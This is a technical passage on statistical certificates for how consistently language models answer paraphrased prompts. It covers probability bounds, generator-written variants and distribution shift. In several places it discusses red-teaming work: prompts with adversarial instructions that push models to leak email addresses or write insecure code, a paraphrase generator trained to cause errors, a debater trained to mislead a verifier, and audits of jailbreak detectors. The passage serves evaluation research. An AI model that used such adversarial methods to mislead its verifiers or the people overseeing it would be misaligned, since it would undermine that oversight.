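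Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, calculate both limits. A checking program, which must always give the same verdict on the same reply, decides whether each finished reply passes. BEAVER repeatedly takes the most probable branch that it hasn't resolved. If the reply is unfinished, it runs the model to get the next tokens, and if the reply is finished, it runs the check. At any moment:

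- The lower limit is the total probability of the replies that have passed.
- The upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of the replies that have failed.

In an example used to illustrate BEAVER, a user asks for a command that lists the files in a folder, and a reply fails if it contains a dangerous command, such as one that deletes files. After eight forward passes, BEAVER has found three passing replies with a total probability of 58% and one failing reply with a probability of 9%. The remaining 33% is unresolved, so the probability of a passing reply is between 58% and 91%. These bounds are valid whenever the search stops and don't require a confidence level.

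Wadhwa and colleagues prove that taking the most probable branch first is the fastest way to resolve every branch above a chosen probability. But the probabilities of the many unlikely branches left over can add up, especially in longer replies. With email addresses of at most 16 tokens, the search took about 19 forward passes per prompt and left an average gap of at most 4.3 percentage points between the lower and upper limits. With sentence continuations of at most 32 tokens, it took about 540 passes, and the average limits on the probability that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 gives a non-toxic reply were 68% and 91%.

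The guarantee also holds only for temperature 1, the length limit used and the chosen checking program. It assumes that the computed token probabilities are exact, although Wadhwa and colleagues report that they vary slightly between runs.

The BEAVER paper reports that its method identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method did, where a risky prompt is one on which the model fails the check more than 10% of the time. This doesn't show that ordinary sampling is inadequate, because the paper's sampling method works differently. It adds up the probabilities of the distinct replies it has seen, so its limits are also certain, but they tighten slowly when there are many different replies. On the toxicity task, Gemma-3-12B gave toxic replies at least 68% of the time on average. A tester who drew 78 replies, about what the same budget allows, could easily show with a Clopper-Pearson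 interval that such a prompt exceeds 10%. BEAVER's advantage over ordinary sampling is that an unlucky sample can't make its verdict on a prompt wrong.

### Sampling the prompts

BEAVER's limits apply to one prompt at a time. To cover a distribution of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts per task, each combining a request with a randomly assembled adversarial instruction. They counted the prompts that BEAVER proved risky and computed a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts in the distribution. Because they counted unresolved prompts as not risky, the interval's lower end is still a valid lower limit on the true share, but its upper end may be too low.

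Their introduction says that, with 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts are risky for all models on all tasks. The paper's own table of results contradicts this:

| Task | Lowest count of risky prompts among five models | Lower limit at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking email addresses | 145 of 300 | 42.6% |
| Writing insecure code | 97 of 300 | 27.1% |
| Toxic text | 54 of 300 | 13.8% |

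The 42% figure is correct only for email addresses. Even there, the 95% confidence level applies to each model's interval separately, so a claim about all five models at once needs a correction. The paper's 99% intervals provide this correction. The lowest of their lower limits is 40.8%, and the chance that any of the five lower limits exceeds the true value is at most 2.5%.

This design separates the two sources of randomness by calculating the probabilities within each prompt and sampling only the prompts. In the email results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, BEAVER proved 153 prompts risky and the other 147 safe. The model leaked an address in about half of its replies on average. It did so at most 10% of the time on the safe prompts, so it must have averaged at least about 85% on the risky ones. Whether this model leaks an address therefore depends much more on the prompt than on random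 sampling. The prompts differed in the people they concerned as well as in their instructions, so wording isn't the only possible cause.

### Bounding disagreement between two prompts

Limits of this kind on two prompts also give limits on how often their answers disagree. For the train question, the checking program could test whether a reply gives 2 hours 35 minutes. Suppose the probability p of that answer is between 0.90 and 0.95 for the anchor prompt, and the probability q is between 0.60 and 0.70 for a paraphrase. The disagreement rate p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) changes in a straight line as either probability changes, so its highest and lowest values occur at the ends of the ranges:

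| | q = 0.60 | q = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.90 | 42% | 34% |
| p = 0.95 | 41% | 32% |

The two prompts therefore disagree between 32% and 42% of the time about whether the answer is 2 hours 35 minutes. The gap between p and q is between 20 and 35 points, so wording accounts for 4 to 12 points of the disagreement. Computing these bounds required no sampling, so they have no confidence level.

This calculation treats all other durations as one answer, so it misses disagreements between two different wrong ones. A tester can allow for these by finding a lower limit on the probability of each common answer under each prompt. Multiplying the two limits for each answer and adding the products gives a lower limit on agreement, and subtracting that from 1 gives an upper limit on disagreement.

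To cover a variant distribution, the tester can draw variants at random and calculate such limits for each one. If all 50 variants disagree with the anchor prompt at most 10% of the time, then with 95% confidence at most 5.8% of the generator's variants disagree with it more often than that. A user can see from this whether a few wordings cause most of the disagreement, but not from a raw disagreement rate of 5%, which could come from a few wordings that always change the answer or from a small chance of disagreement on every wording.

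The method requires the model's token probabilities, so it works for models with public weights and for developers testing their own models, but not for an outsider who can only see replies. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are harder to test, because the reasoning is far too long for the tree search. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each prompt and calculated limits only for the answer that follows each chain. With a version of DeepSeek-R1, the answer was provably risky after some chains and provably safe after others on 7 of 10 toxicity prompts and 9 of 10 coding prompts. For such models, much of the randomness within a prompt may come from the reasoning, which the tester has to sample.

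## What is guaranteed when a model writes the variants

The bounds so far apply to variants drawn from a distribution, but testers rarely specify that distribution. They usually give a language model an instruction such as "rephrase this question without changing its meaning" and test the outputs. The variant distribution is then the model's output distribution given that instruction.

For the train question, the certificate's full claim is:

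> With 95% confidence, the inconsistency rate is at most 5.8% for variants that generator G writes from this anchor prompt using this instruction, temperature, model version and filters.

The certificate doesn't bound the inconsistency rate over all paraphrases or over what users type. A question has countless paraphrases and no natural way to weight them, so the rate over all of them is undefined until someone decides how probable each one is.

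In the extreme case, a generator at temperature 0 writes practically the same paraphrase in all 50 draws. If the target model handles that paraphrase well, the 5.8% bound is correct, but it covers only that wording.

The claim is also specific to the anchor prompt, because a generator that starts from a different wording will write different paraphrases. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) construct a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. To prove that this still holds when users reword the questions, they assume that paraphrasing a paraphrase gives the same distribution of wordings as paraphrasing the original, but they acknowledge that their own generator may violate this assumption.

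### Many variants from one call

Asking for twenty variants in one call is cheaper than making twenty calls, but the variants aren't independent draws. The generator writes the seventh with the first six in its context, so it will probably avoid repeating them and may keep to the style it started with.

Suppose the generator writes the whole list in a telegraphic style in one call out of ten, and the target model changes its answer on every telegraphic variant and no others. The inconsistency rate is 10%. A tester who makes three calls and collects 60 variants has a 73% chance of getting no telegraphic variants, and would then falsely report a rate of at most 4.9%. With 60 independent draws, the chance of getting none would be about 0.2%.

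The simplest solution is to make a separate call for each variant, with the same instruction and no memory of earlier calls. A tester who already has lists of variants can pick one variant at random from each, or treat each list as one observation. If 59 lists contain no inconsistent variant, with 95% confidence at most 5% of all such lists contain one, and the inconsistency rate for a random variant from a random list can't be higher than that.

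### Duplicates

Separate calls often return the same wording, and removing the repeats can bias the estimated inconsistency rate. Suppose half of the generator's output is one wording, the other half never repeats, and the target model changes its answer only on the repeated wording. The inconsistency rate is then 50%. Fifty draws contain about 25 copies of the repeated wording, so removing the repeats leaves about 26 variants with one inconsistency, or 4%.

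The error can also go the other way. If the target model keeps its answer on the favourite wording but changes it on a tenth of the rare ones, the true rate is 5%, while the sample without repeats gives about 10%. The size of the error depends on how many variants the tester drew, so the sample without repeats doesn't represent any fixed distribution.

If the target model's answers are deterministic, a tester can save the answer to each wording and reuse it for every copy instead of querying the model again. At a temperature above 0, each copy needs a fresh reply.

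Xin and colleagues drop repeated paraphrases, although their proofs assume independent draws. This does little harm to their basic guarantee, which relies on comparing whole questions that all go through the same procedure. A certificate for a single question relies on counts of individual paraphrases, so dropping repeats would invalidate it.

### Filters

A filter that checks each variant separately keeps the draws independent. If D(v) is the probability that the generator writes variant v, and the filter accepts a share s of the generator's output, each accepted variant has probability D(v)/s. The certificate is valid for this filtered distribution. For example, Faghih and colleagues filter out near-copies of the original prompt, so a certificate built on their paraphrases wouldn't cover a user who changes one word.

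Stricter filters can change the measured rate. Faghih and colleagues tested a filter that kept a paraphrase of a GSM8K question only if GPT-5 also judged it equivalent. With this filter, the share of questions for which GPT-4.1's majority label differed from its original label fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. The share fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but rose slightly for the smallest Qwen 3 model, from 17.7% to 18.8%.

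The second judge may have removed paraphrases that changed the question, or valid but difficult ones. The first explanation fits the pattern somewhat better. Paraphrases that change the question would add roughly the same number of percentage points to every model's rate, so removing them would reduce a 3% rate by a larger fraction than an 18% rate.

A filter for faulty paraphrases should never depend on the target model's answers. Thomas and Thomas propose an audit for FormInv that flags a paraphrase as faulty when at least six of nine models answer the original wording correctly but the paraphrase incorrectly. The audit costs under $10 and needs no expert to check the paraphrases, so it is a good way to find candidates for human review. Using it as an automatic filter for a certificate would remove valid paraphrases that most models answer incorrectly, so the certificate would not count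 those inconsistencies.

Models do share mistakes of this kind. In a pilot by Thomas and Thomas, several models accepted the false claim that two sets are equal whenever their intersection equals the first set. Leaving the target model off the panel makes the certificate valid again, but only for a distribution that excludes wordings that are hard for most other models.

### Retries and fallbacks

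Generators sometimes return an empty reply, a copy of the question or a paragraph of commentary. Xin and colleagues describe in full how their program handles such failures when it rewords test questions:

1. The program picks one of seven short instructions at random and asks a model for a paraphrase at temperature 0.7.
2. It cleans the reply and accepts it if it isn't empty, differs from the original and ends with a question mark.
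3. If the reply fails, the program tries again with a stricter instruction that allows one line of at most 20 words.
4. If that fails too, fixed rules edit the original question, for example by replacing "Which of the following" with "Which option".

The result is a mixture of three distributions. Let D1 be the distribution of accepted first attempts, D2 that of accepted retries, and D3 that of rule-based edits. If a share a of first attempts and a share b of retries succeed, the variants come from:

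D = a D1 + (1 − a) b D2 + (1 − a)(1 − b) D3

The draws are still independent, so a certificate is valid for the mixture D. But rule-based edits probably change answers less often than free paraphrases do. If 20% of the variants are rule-based edits that never change the answer, and the target model changes its answer on 10% of the others, the overall rate is 8%. The share of rule-based edits also varies between questions, because the generator fails more often on some than on others.

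A tester can avoid the mixture by repeating the first instruction until a reply passes. The sample then comes from D1 alone, although a difficult question may take many attempts. If that is impractical, the tester can still record which step produced each variant to show how much of the sample comes from the fallback.

### Updates

Many testers access the generator and the target model through a provider, which can replace either model without changing its name. A certificate computed before the change applies only to the old pair of models.

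If only the target model has changed, the tester can run the saved variants on the new version and compute a new certificate. The variants are still independent draws from the generator, as long as nobody used them to train or select the new target model. If the generator has changed, nobody can repeat the test on a fresh sample from the old distribution. A generator with public weights avoids this problem.

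If a model is updated halfway through sampling, the draws come from two distributions. A clean sample still bounds the average rate over the draws, but that average describes a mixture of the two versions, and no one will use that mixture again.

### Variants that change the meaning

A generator sometimes writes a variant with a different meaning from the original prompt. If "How long is the journey?" becomes "When does the train arrive?", the target model should change its answer, but the comparison rule counts the change as an inconsistency.

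Let e be the share of variants that change the meaning, and d the inconsistency rate among them. If v is the rate among valid variants, the overall rate r is:

r = e d + (1 − e) v

Solving for v gives:

v = (r − e d) / (1 − e)

The tester usually doesn't know d, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in these two values gives the range for v:

(r − e) / (1 − e) ≤ v ≤ r / (1 − e)

If e is larger than r, the lower end is 0. If the overall rate r is 12% and the share e of variants that change the meaning is 10%, the rate among valid variants is between 2.2% and 13.3%. At the lower end, the variants that change the meaning account for 10 of the 12 percentage points.

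Changed meanings therefore do more damage to a claim that a model is inconsistent than to a certificate that it is consistent. If 10% of the variants change the meaning, the 5.8% limit for the train question rises only to 6.5% for valid variants. (This treats the 10% as known. A tester who estimates it must split the allowed error, as with a judge's miss rate.)

With a small sample, people can read all the variants. If they judge 45 of the 50 valid, and all 45 agree with the anchor prompt, the limit for valid variants is 6.4%, without the formula. They should read the variants before seeing the target model's answers, because knowing that an answer changed may tempt them to find a difference in the question.

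FormInv shows how often a good generator can change the meaning. Thomas and Thomas had GPT-4o write one paraphrase of each theorem in each applicable category, such as reordering a comparison or replacing a term with its definition, and told it to preserve the exact logical content. Even so, 7 of the 15 paraphrases they audited in the category that rewords logical connectives changed the meaning.

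One theorem states that a number that divides both m and n also divides their sum. GPT-4o paraphrased this as saying that a number divides a sum exactly when it divides each part. This is false because 3 divides 2 + 4 but divides neither 2 nor 4. The benchmark counted it as a failure when models correctly rejected the paraphrase. Removing the faulty paraphrases cut the failure rate in this category from 22.2% to about 11%.

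These figures come from a very small sample. The 22.2% is consistent with four failures among 18 paraphrases per model, so one paraphrase changes it by more than five points. Even if the 15 audited paraphrases were a random sample, 7 out of 15 would be compatible with a true share from 21% to 73%. The two annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Across all categories, Thomas and Thomas flagged only 11 of 366 items.

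Automatic checks can miss these errors. Thomas and Thomas also examined MathCheck, a published benchmark whose paraphrases GPT-4 Turbo wrote. They read 40 of its 129 question groups by hand and found four with faulty or ambiguous paraphrases, such as one that turned "four times as old" into "four times more than". Their automatic audit flagged none of these four, because the models gave the intended answer anyway, but it did flag four other groups.

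Changed meanings may also explain part of the accuracy drop that Faghih and colleagues measured. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of the original questions correctly but averaged 89.7% across the wordings. Human annotators disagreed with the paraphrase checks on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs. If the paraphrase asked a different question in all of those pairs, that could account for the whole drop. Some disagreements were probably harmless, so this is an upper limit on the effect.

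### Wordings that have not appeared

A tester can estimate from the sample how much of the generator's output they haven't seen. If N1 wordings appear exactly once among n draws, the probability that the next variant is a new wording is about:

N1 / n

I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Setting aside each draw in turn shows why it works. A draw's wording is missing from the other n − 1 draws exactly when it appears once in the full sample, which is true for a share N1/n of the draws. Each check imitates drawing one new variant after n − 1 others.

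If 30 of 50 sampled variants have a wording that appears only once in the sample, the next variant has about a 60% chance of having a new wording. The certificate already accounts for this, because it bounds the rate for a random new variant, whether or not its wording was in the sample. The estimate matters to anyone who relies on a list of checked wordings, because approving the answers to every wording in this sample would cover only about 40% of the variants the generator writes next.

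An estimate near 0% after 50 draws also means that the generator keeps returning to a few wordings, so the certificate covers little variety. For long prompts, nearly every draw will differ by at least a comma, so the estimate will be close to 100%.

N1/n has no confidence level, but the tester can get one by drawing a second sample. The tester fixes the list of wordings seen so far, draws fresh variants and counts how many aren't on the list. This count follows a binomial distribution, so the Clopper-Pearson limit applies. If 59 fresh variants are all on the list, then with 95% confidence, wordings not on the list make up at most 5% of the generator's output.

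### A generator trained to cause errors

A generator designed to find a model's weak points should give a much higher inconsistency rate than an ordinary one. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained such a generator by reinforcement learning, starting from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In the first stage, the generator received a reward for paraphrases that a judge model accepted as equivalent and that differed from its other attempts. The second stage added a reward when a paraphrase led a question-answering model to give a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly in the original wording. Paraphrases that the judge rejected received no reward.

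Yu and colleagues compared this generator with untrained ones, using Qwen2.5-7B as the target model. They took the 323 TruthfulQA questions that the target model had answered correctly and gave it one paraphrase of each. The error rate ranged from 30% to 51%, depending on the generator. But a paraphrase that the judge rejected counted as no error, so generators that often changed the meaning got lower rates. Dividing by the share of accepted paraphrases roughly corrects for this:

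| Generator | Paraphrases accepted | Error rate as published | Error rate among accepted paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | 30.3% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 38.4% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.2% | 41.8% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.7% | 50.8% | 52% |
| Hallucination-R1 | 87.5% | 45.5% | 52% |

The last column is approximate because the acceptance shares appear to cover all the TruthfulQA questions, not just these 323. Its values range only from 45% to 52%, and differences that small could be due to chance. The untrained DeepSeek-V3 did as well as the trained generator. Most of the published spread therefore reflects how often each generator preserved the meaning.

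All five rates may be so high because every generator received the same instruction, which asked for wordings that expose the target model's weaknesses and suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. Faghih and colleagues asked for ordinary rewordings instead, and Qwen2.5-7B's majority label differed from its original label on 17.5% of TruthfulQA questions. The two studies measure different things, so the instruction doesn't explain the whole gap.

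Training the generator had a clearer effect when the target model was Llama-3.1-8B. The error rate among accepted paraphrases was about 53% for the untrained 3-billion-parameter generator and 63% for the trained one. The trained generator's paraphrases also caused errors in models it hadn't trained against, although GPT-5, the strongest model tested, answered only 6% of its TruthfulQA questions incorrectly.

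A certificate based on such a generator is valid if training ends before sampling begins. The test would be demanding, and its bound would probably be well above the rate for ordinary rewordings.

### The mix of rewordings

The instruction also determines which kinds of rewording a generator produces, and models differ in their error rates on each kind. In FormInv's set of 50 theorems, GPT-4o made no errors when a paraphrase reversed a comparison (from "√x is at least 0" to "0 is at most √x"), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the time. When the paraphrase replaced a term with its definition, GPT-4o failed 10% of the time and Claude Sonnet 6%.

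A generator that replaced terms and reversed comparisons equally often would give error rates of 5% for GPT-4o and 11% for Claude Sonnet. If it replaced terms nine times out of ten, the rates would be 9% and 7%, and Claude Sonnet would look more consistent. These figures are uncertain, because only a dozen or so paraphrases reversed a comparison, and Claude Sonnet's failure rate on them fell to 8.3% when Thomas and Thomas extended the set to 103 theorems. But the same calculation applies to any two models that tend to fail on different kinds of paraphrase.

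Drawing more variants doesn't remove this dependence on the generator. Thomas and Thomas calculate that seven paraphrases determine a model's accuracy on one theorem only to within 51 percentage points, and that a margin of 20 points requires at least 46 paraphrases. For the share of theorems that a model gets right in every wording, they give margins of 12 points with 50 theorems and 6 points with 200. These margins account for chance in the sample, but not for the way GPT-4o tends to write paraphrases.

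### A generator related to the target model

Testers often generate variants with the target model itself or with another model from the same developer. The certificate is still valid for that generator, but the rate of inconsistent answers is likely to be lower than with an unrelated one. A model writes phrasings that are probable under its own training, and these are probably also common in a related model's training. The two models may also misinterpret a phrase in the same way. If both treat "four times more than" as "four times as many as", the generator will use one as a paraphrase of the other and the target model will give the expected answer, even though a careful reader may see a different question.

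The direct evidence for such an effect is weak. In the experiments by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, judged them and was also one of the 13 target models. On both mathematical benchmarks, its majority label differed from its original label less often than any other model's did, including the larger GPT-4.1's. But the margins were only a handful of questions, and on TruthfulQA the two labels differed less often for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4.1-mini.

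For three of the four paraphrases flagged in the MathCheck audit, GPT-4o was the only model that had answered correctly. Its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, had written them, so GPT-4o may have understood what the faulty wording was meant to say. Removing the four paraphrases dropped GPT-4o from second place to fourth among four models. If each model were equally likely to be the only one correct, it would be the same model all three times in 1 case out of 16, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

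Thomas and Thomas also compared true theorems with false variations of them. At least one rewording changed Claude Sonnet's correct answer for 12.8% of the true statements but only 6.7% of the false ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 39.6% and 14.6%. GPT-4o paraphrased the true statements and Claude the false ones, which Thomas and Thomas argue rules out an effect of the generator. But each generator paraphrased only one kind of statement, so both Claude models may have been more consistent on the false statements partly because Claude wrote the rewordings.

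Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on paraphrases from four generators, including itself. When it wrote the paraphrases, it answered 10.8% of one benchmark's questions correctly in every accepted wording, compared with about 6% when any of the others wrote them. But in a separate test, Qwen3-8B's paraphrases were mostly near-copies of the original questions, with a diversity score of 0.48, while the other three generators scored between 0.88 and 0.93. Near-copies would probably have made the model look more consistent whichever generator wrote them.

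The same caution applies to judge models that decide whether a paraphrase is valid. In the comparison of five generators, DeepSeek-V3 was both the judge and one of the generators, so its 97.7% acceptance rate comes from judging its own paraphrases. Human annotators checked only the trained generator's paraphrases, on a sample of 100 questions. They accepted 83%, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% on the full set. A tester can reduce the risk by using a generator, a judge and a target model from three different developers, or by issuing a separate certificate for each of several generators.

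## Applying a certificate to other distributions of wordings

The train certificate bounds the inconsistency rate for generator G's paraphrases, but users will word the question differently. A bound for one distribution of wordings carries over to another only if the two are close. Closeness can mean a small total variation distance, or a limit on how much more often users choose any given wording than the generator does.

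### Adding the distance

Let D(v) be the probability that the generator writes wording v, and U(v) the probability that a user does. Let h(v) be the probability that the target model's answer to v is inconsistent with its answer to the anchor prompt. The inconsistency rates for the generator and for users are:

r_D = Σ D(v) h(v) and r_U = Σ U(v) h(v)

The difference r_U − r_D is Σ [U(v) − D(v)] h(v). It is largest when the model is always inconsistent on the wordings that users choose more often than the generator does, and never on the others. The sum of U(v) − D(v) over those wordings is the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It follows that:

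r_U ≤ r_D + d

A bound of 6% therefore becomes 16% when the distance between the two distributions is 0.1. Suppose the generator uses three wordings with probabilities of 60%, 34% and 6%, while users choose them with probabilities of 50%, 34% and 16%. If the model changes its answer only on the third wording, the rate of changed answers is 6% for the generator and 16% for users, so adding less than 10 percentage points would not be safe in general.

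The rule adds the full distance d to r_D, even when r_D is very low. Testing more variants can lower r_D but not d, so at a distance of 0.1 the bound for users cannot fall below 10%.

### Multiplying by the largest ratio

Suppose no wording is more than c times as likely from users as from the generator, so U(v) ≤ c D(v) for every v. Replacing U(v) with c D(v) in the formula for r_U gives:

r_U ≤ c r_D

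With a ratio of 5, a bound of 6% becomes 30%. The inconsistency rate for users could reach 30% if the generator wrote a fragment such as "train 14:10 to 16:45 how long" in one variant out of five, users wrote only the same kinds of fragment, and the model was inconsistent only on fragments. A 6% inconsistency rate over all the generator's variants would then mean a 30% rate on fragments. The distance in this example is 0.8, so the first rule would give a bound of 86%.

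Under this rule, unlike the distance rule, the tester can keep lowering the bound for users by sampling more variants. To certify a 5% bound for users at a ratio of 5, the tester needs a 1% bound for the generator. That takes 299 variants without an inconsistency, compared with 59 for a 5% bound for the generator.

If users write a wording that the generator never produces, the ratio of its frequency among users to its frequency in the generator's output is infinite. A tester can still bound the failure rate by assuming that the model fails on all such wordings. If wordings with a ratio above c make up a share s of what users write, then r_U, the failure rate on users' wordings, is at most c r_D + s, where r_D is the failure rate on the generator's wordings. For example, if the ratio is at most 1.5 for 99% of what users write and unlimited for the other 1%, a 6% bound on r_D becomes a 10%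 bound on r_U.

### When the wordings don't overlap

If the generator and the users share no wordings, the distance is 1 and the ratio is infinite, so under both rules the failure rate on users' wordings could be as high as 100%. No rule can do better without an assumption about the target model, because a model that is consistent only on the generator's wordings would pass the test as often as one that is consistent on every wording.

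The generator's settings remove some of the overlap. Xin and colleagues reword test questions with a program that samples using a "top-p" of 0.9. At each step, it discards all but the most likely tokens that together have 90% of the probability. Any wording that contains a discarded token has probability zero. If users picked such a token 5% of the time, the generator could not produce 54% of their 15-token wordings.

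A tester can merge wordings that differ only in capitals or punctuation, which increases the overlap. The certificate then also depends on the target model treating the merged wordings alike.

### Why the distance is hard to estimate

Showing that two distributions are far apart is easy, because a single event gives a lower limit on the distance. If 30% of users leave out the question mark and 5% of the generator's variants do, the distance is at least 0.25. An upper limit is harder to establish because it has to hold for every event at once. If a tester collects 1,000 wordings from each source and finds none in common, the sources might share no wordings at all, but two identical sources that each chose evenly among a billion wordings would almost always give the same result.

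People's judgments of realism also don't establish that generated prompts have the same distribution as users' prompts. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), people ranked the prompts in 120 sets by how likely a real person would be to type them into a chatbot. Each set had three prompts on the same topic, one from a real user, one built from a template and one written by a language model. The real and model-written prompts had nearly the same average rank, 1.25 and 1.26, while the templated ones averaged 1.53. This shows that the individual model-written prompts were plausible. A generator that repeated one plausible prompt would rank just as well, although its distribution would be nothing like the users'.

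Research on search engines has compared human and model-written wordings more directly. Studies cited in *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) found more than fifty human wordings for a single information need, and language models could reproduce such variants only "to a limited extent", although the searches returned similar documents. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) describes a comparison in which model-written queries had more varied syntax than human ones but gave different results when used to evaluate search systems. A generator's output can therefore be varied without resembling what people write.

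### Reweighting with known probabilities

The tester can do better than either rule if the probability of each variant is computable under both distributions. This is possible for two generators with public weights, or for one such generator under two instructions or temperatures. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) uses a method called rejection sampling:

1. For each variant v from the first distribution, compute the ratio w(v) = U(v)/D(v). The tester also needs a number b that no ratio exceeds.
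2. Keep the variant with probability w(v)/b and discard it otherwise.
3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson limit from the variants kept, which are independent draws from the second distribution.

On average the tester keeps one variant in b. At b = 5, keeping 59 variants takes about 295 draws, almost the same as the 299 that the ratio rule needs for a 5% bound. The ratio rule needs all 299 to be consistent, while this method ignores inconsistencies on discarded variants. Anyone who can compute the second distribution's probabilities can usually sample from it too, so the method mainly helps when people have already judged the answers to the first set of variants.

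The largest ratio, b, grows quickly with the length of the wording. If each token can be up to 1.2 times as likely under the second distribution as under the first, b is about 15 for a 15-token wording and 237 for a 30-token one. It is even harder to determine b for a generator that reasons before it writes, because the probability of a wording is then a sum over every possible chain of reasoning.

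Nobody can compute these probabilities for human users, so a tester would have to estimate the ratios. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) allows for errors in such estimates by computing an interval for each ratio and requiring the guarantee to hold for every value in the intervals, which makes the result more conservative. The method uses a finite number of ratios, one for each class of item. A tester could apply it to wordings by sorting them into types, such as full sentences and fragments, but would have to assume that users and the generator produce wordings with the same probabilities within each type.

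### Several generators

A tester can also cover more distributions of wordings by certifying several generators. If generator j has inconsistency rate r_j and produces a share w_j of the wordings, the overall rate is Σ w_j r_j. This weighted average can't exceed the largest r_j, so an upper limit on the largest r_j holds for every mixture of the generators, even if the tester doesn't know the shares.

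The simplest way to get such a limit is the Bonferroni correction. With three generators, each gets a third of the 5% allowed error, or 1.67%. If each produces 50 variants and the target model is consistent on all of them, the limit for each is 1 − 0.0167^(1/50) = 7.9%. All three limits hold together with 95% confidence, so 7.9% is also a limit for every mixture of the three.

Wang and colleagues prove that a tester who reports only the worst limit does not need to split the error among the generators. One of the generators has the highest true rate, though nobody knows which. The worst limit is at least as high as that generator's own limit, so it can be too low only if that generator's limit is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. The three generators therefore share a limit of 5.8%, the same as for one generator. The argument holds only if the tester includes every generator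 tested, even the one with the worst result.

Splitting the error probability is still worthwhile when the tester knows what share of users' wordings resembles each generator's. Suppose one generator writes 300 variants and another writes 50, all consistent, and 90% of users' wordings resemble those of the first. If each generator gets half the error probability, the limits are 1.2% and 7.1%, and their weighted average is 1.8%. Without splitting, the common limit would be 5.8%, because the smaller sample determines it.

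The distance rule also applies to mixtures of the generators. If users' wordings lie within a distance d of some mixture, their rate is at most the worst limit plus d. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds for all mixtures and distances at once with the original confidence, so the tester can look for the closest mixture after seeing the results.

### The debate audit

Wang and colleagues apply the common bound to their verifiers trained on debate transcripts. In some of the debates, one debater defended the right answer to the question under debate while trying to mislead the verifier about a related, hidden one. The audit of each hidden question has two stages:

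- **Search.** GPT-5.6 Terra writes a batch of 100 paraphrases. If the trained verifier shows damage on any of them, the audit reports it and stops.
- **Test.** Otherwise GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8 each write up to 100 new paraphrases, using a separate call for each one. The audit stops if it finds damage.

The paraphrases in the search can depend on each other because they are not used to compute the bound. The test requires independent draws, a fixed prompt and settings for each generator, and the same rule for accepting paraphrases throughout. If none of the 100 paraphrases from each generator shows damage, then with 95% confidence a new paraphrase has at least a 0.05^(1/100) = 97.0% probability of causing no damage, whether it comes from either generator or any mixture of them. Splitting the 5% error between the two generators would lower this bound to 96.4%.

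Wang and colleagues set the threshold for damage using verifiers they had deliberately trained to give wrong answers to the hidden questions. They recorded the worst damage score on each question and used the 25th percentile of these scores as the threshold. About a quarter of the questions therefore pass even for a verifier trained to answer wrongly, so passing is weaker evidence than the 97% suggests.

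On the first benchmark, the search found damage on 103 of 222 questions for the gpt-oss-20b verifiers trained on misleading debates and on 90 for those trained on honest ones. On the second, the counts were 40 and 35 out of 101. The misled verifiers had nevertheless answered more hidden questions correctly than the honestly trained ones on the first benchmark, which supports auditing individual questions instead of relying on average accuracy.

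The evidence that misleading debates cause more damage is weaker. If the counts came from separate sets of questions, differences this large would arise by chance about 20% of the time on the first benchmark and more often on the second. A paired analysis of the same questions might be more sensitive. The difference went in the same direction for the other two verifier models, but the misled verifiers also trained on fewer debates (184 instead of 222 on the first benchmark), which could account for part of the difference.

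The audit doesn't estimate the distance between its two generators and any other source of wordings, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge can be hard to compute. Their numerical bounds therefore apply only to paraphrases from those generators and to mixtures of them. The theorem for nearby distributions requires that distance, so the audit gives no numerical bound for other sources.

### Treating the original as one more paraphrase

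Some methods avoid measuring a distance by assuming that the original prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their places leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If a user's wording is exchangeable with 19 generated paraphrases, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the only one that gets a different answer, so the chance that it is the user's wording is at most 1 in 20.

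*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi) uses the exchangeability assumption to build a test for classifiers that score prompts. The test computes a p-value from the rank of the original prompt's score among the scores of its paraphrases. Under exchangeability every rank is equally likely, so the p-values from many harmless prompts should be evenly spread.

On 150 harmless prompts and five classifiers, the p-values did not follow the expected distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative shares, ranged from 0.13 to 0.28. If each distance was computed from 150 independent p-values, chance alone would produce one above about 0.11 at most 5% of the time.

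Sensitivity to wording alone can't explain uneven ranks, because exchangeable prompts have evenly spread ranks whatever the classifier does. Unless tied scores distort the spread, the original prompts must differ systematically from the paraphrases, which is plausible when people write the originals and a model writes the paraphrases. A tester can check for such a difference by training a program to pick out the original from a group of 20. If it succeeds clearly more than 5% of the time on new groups, the prompts are not exchangeable.

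### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

Xin and colleagues assume that paraphrasing a paraphrase gives the same distribution of wordings as paraphrasing the original, a property they call distributional closedness. Their method scores possible answers by averaging over six paraphrases of a question and sets its cut-off using questions in their original wording. If a user rewords a question, closedness ensures that the six paraphrases come from the same distribution as paraphrases of the original, so the cut-off stays valid.

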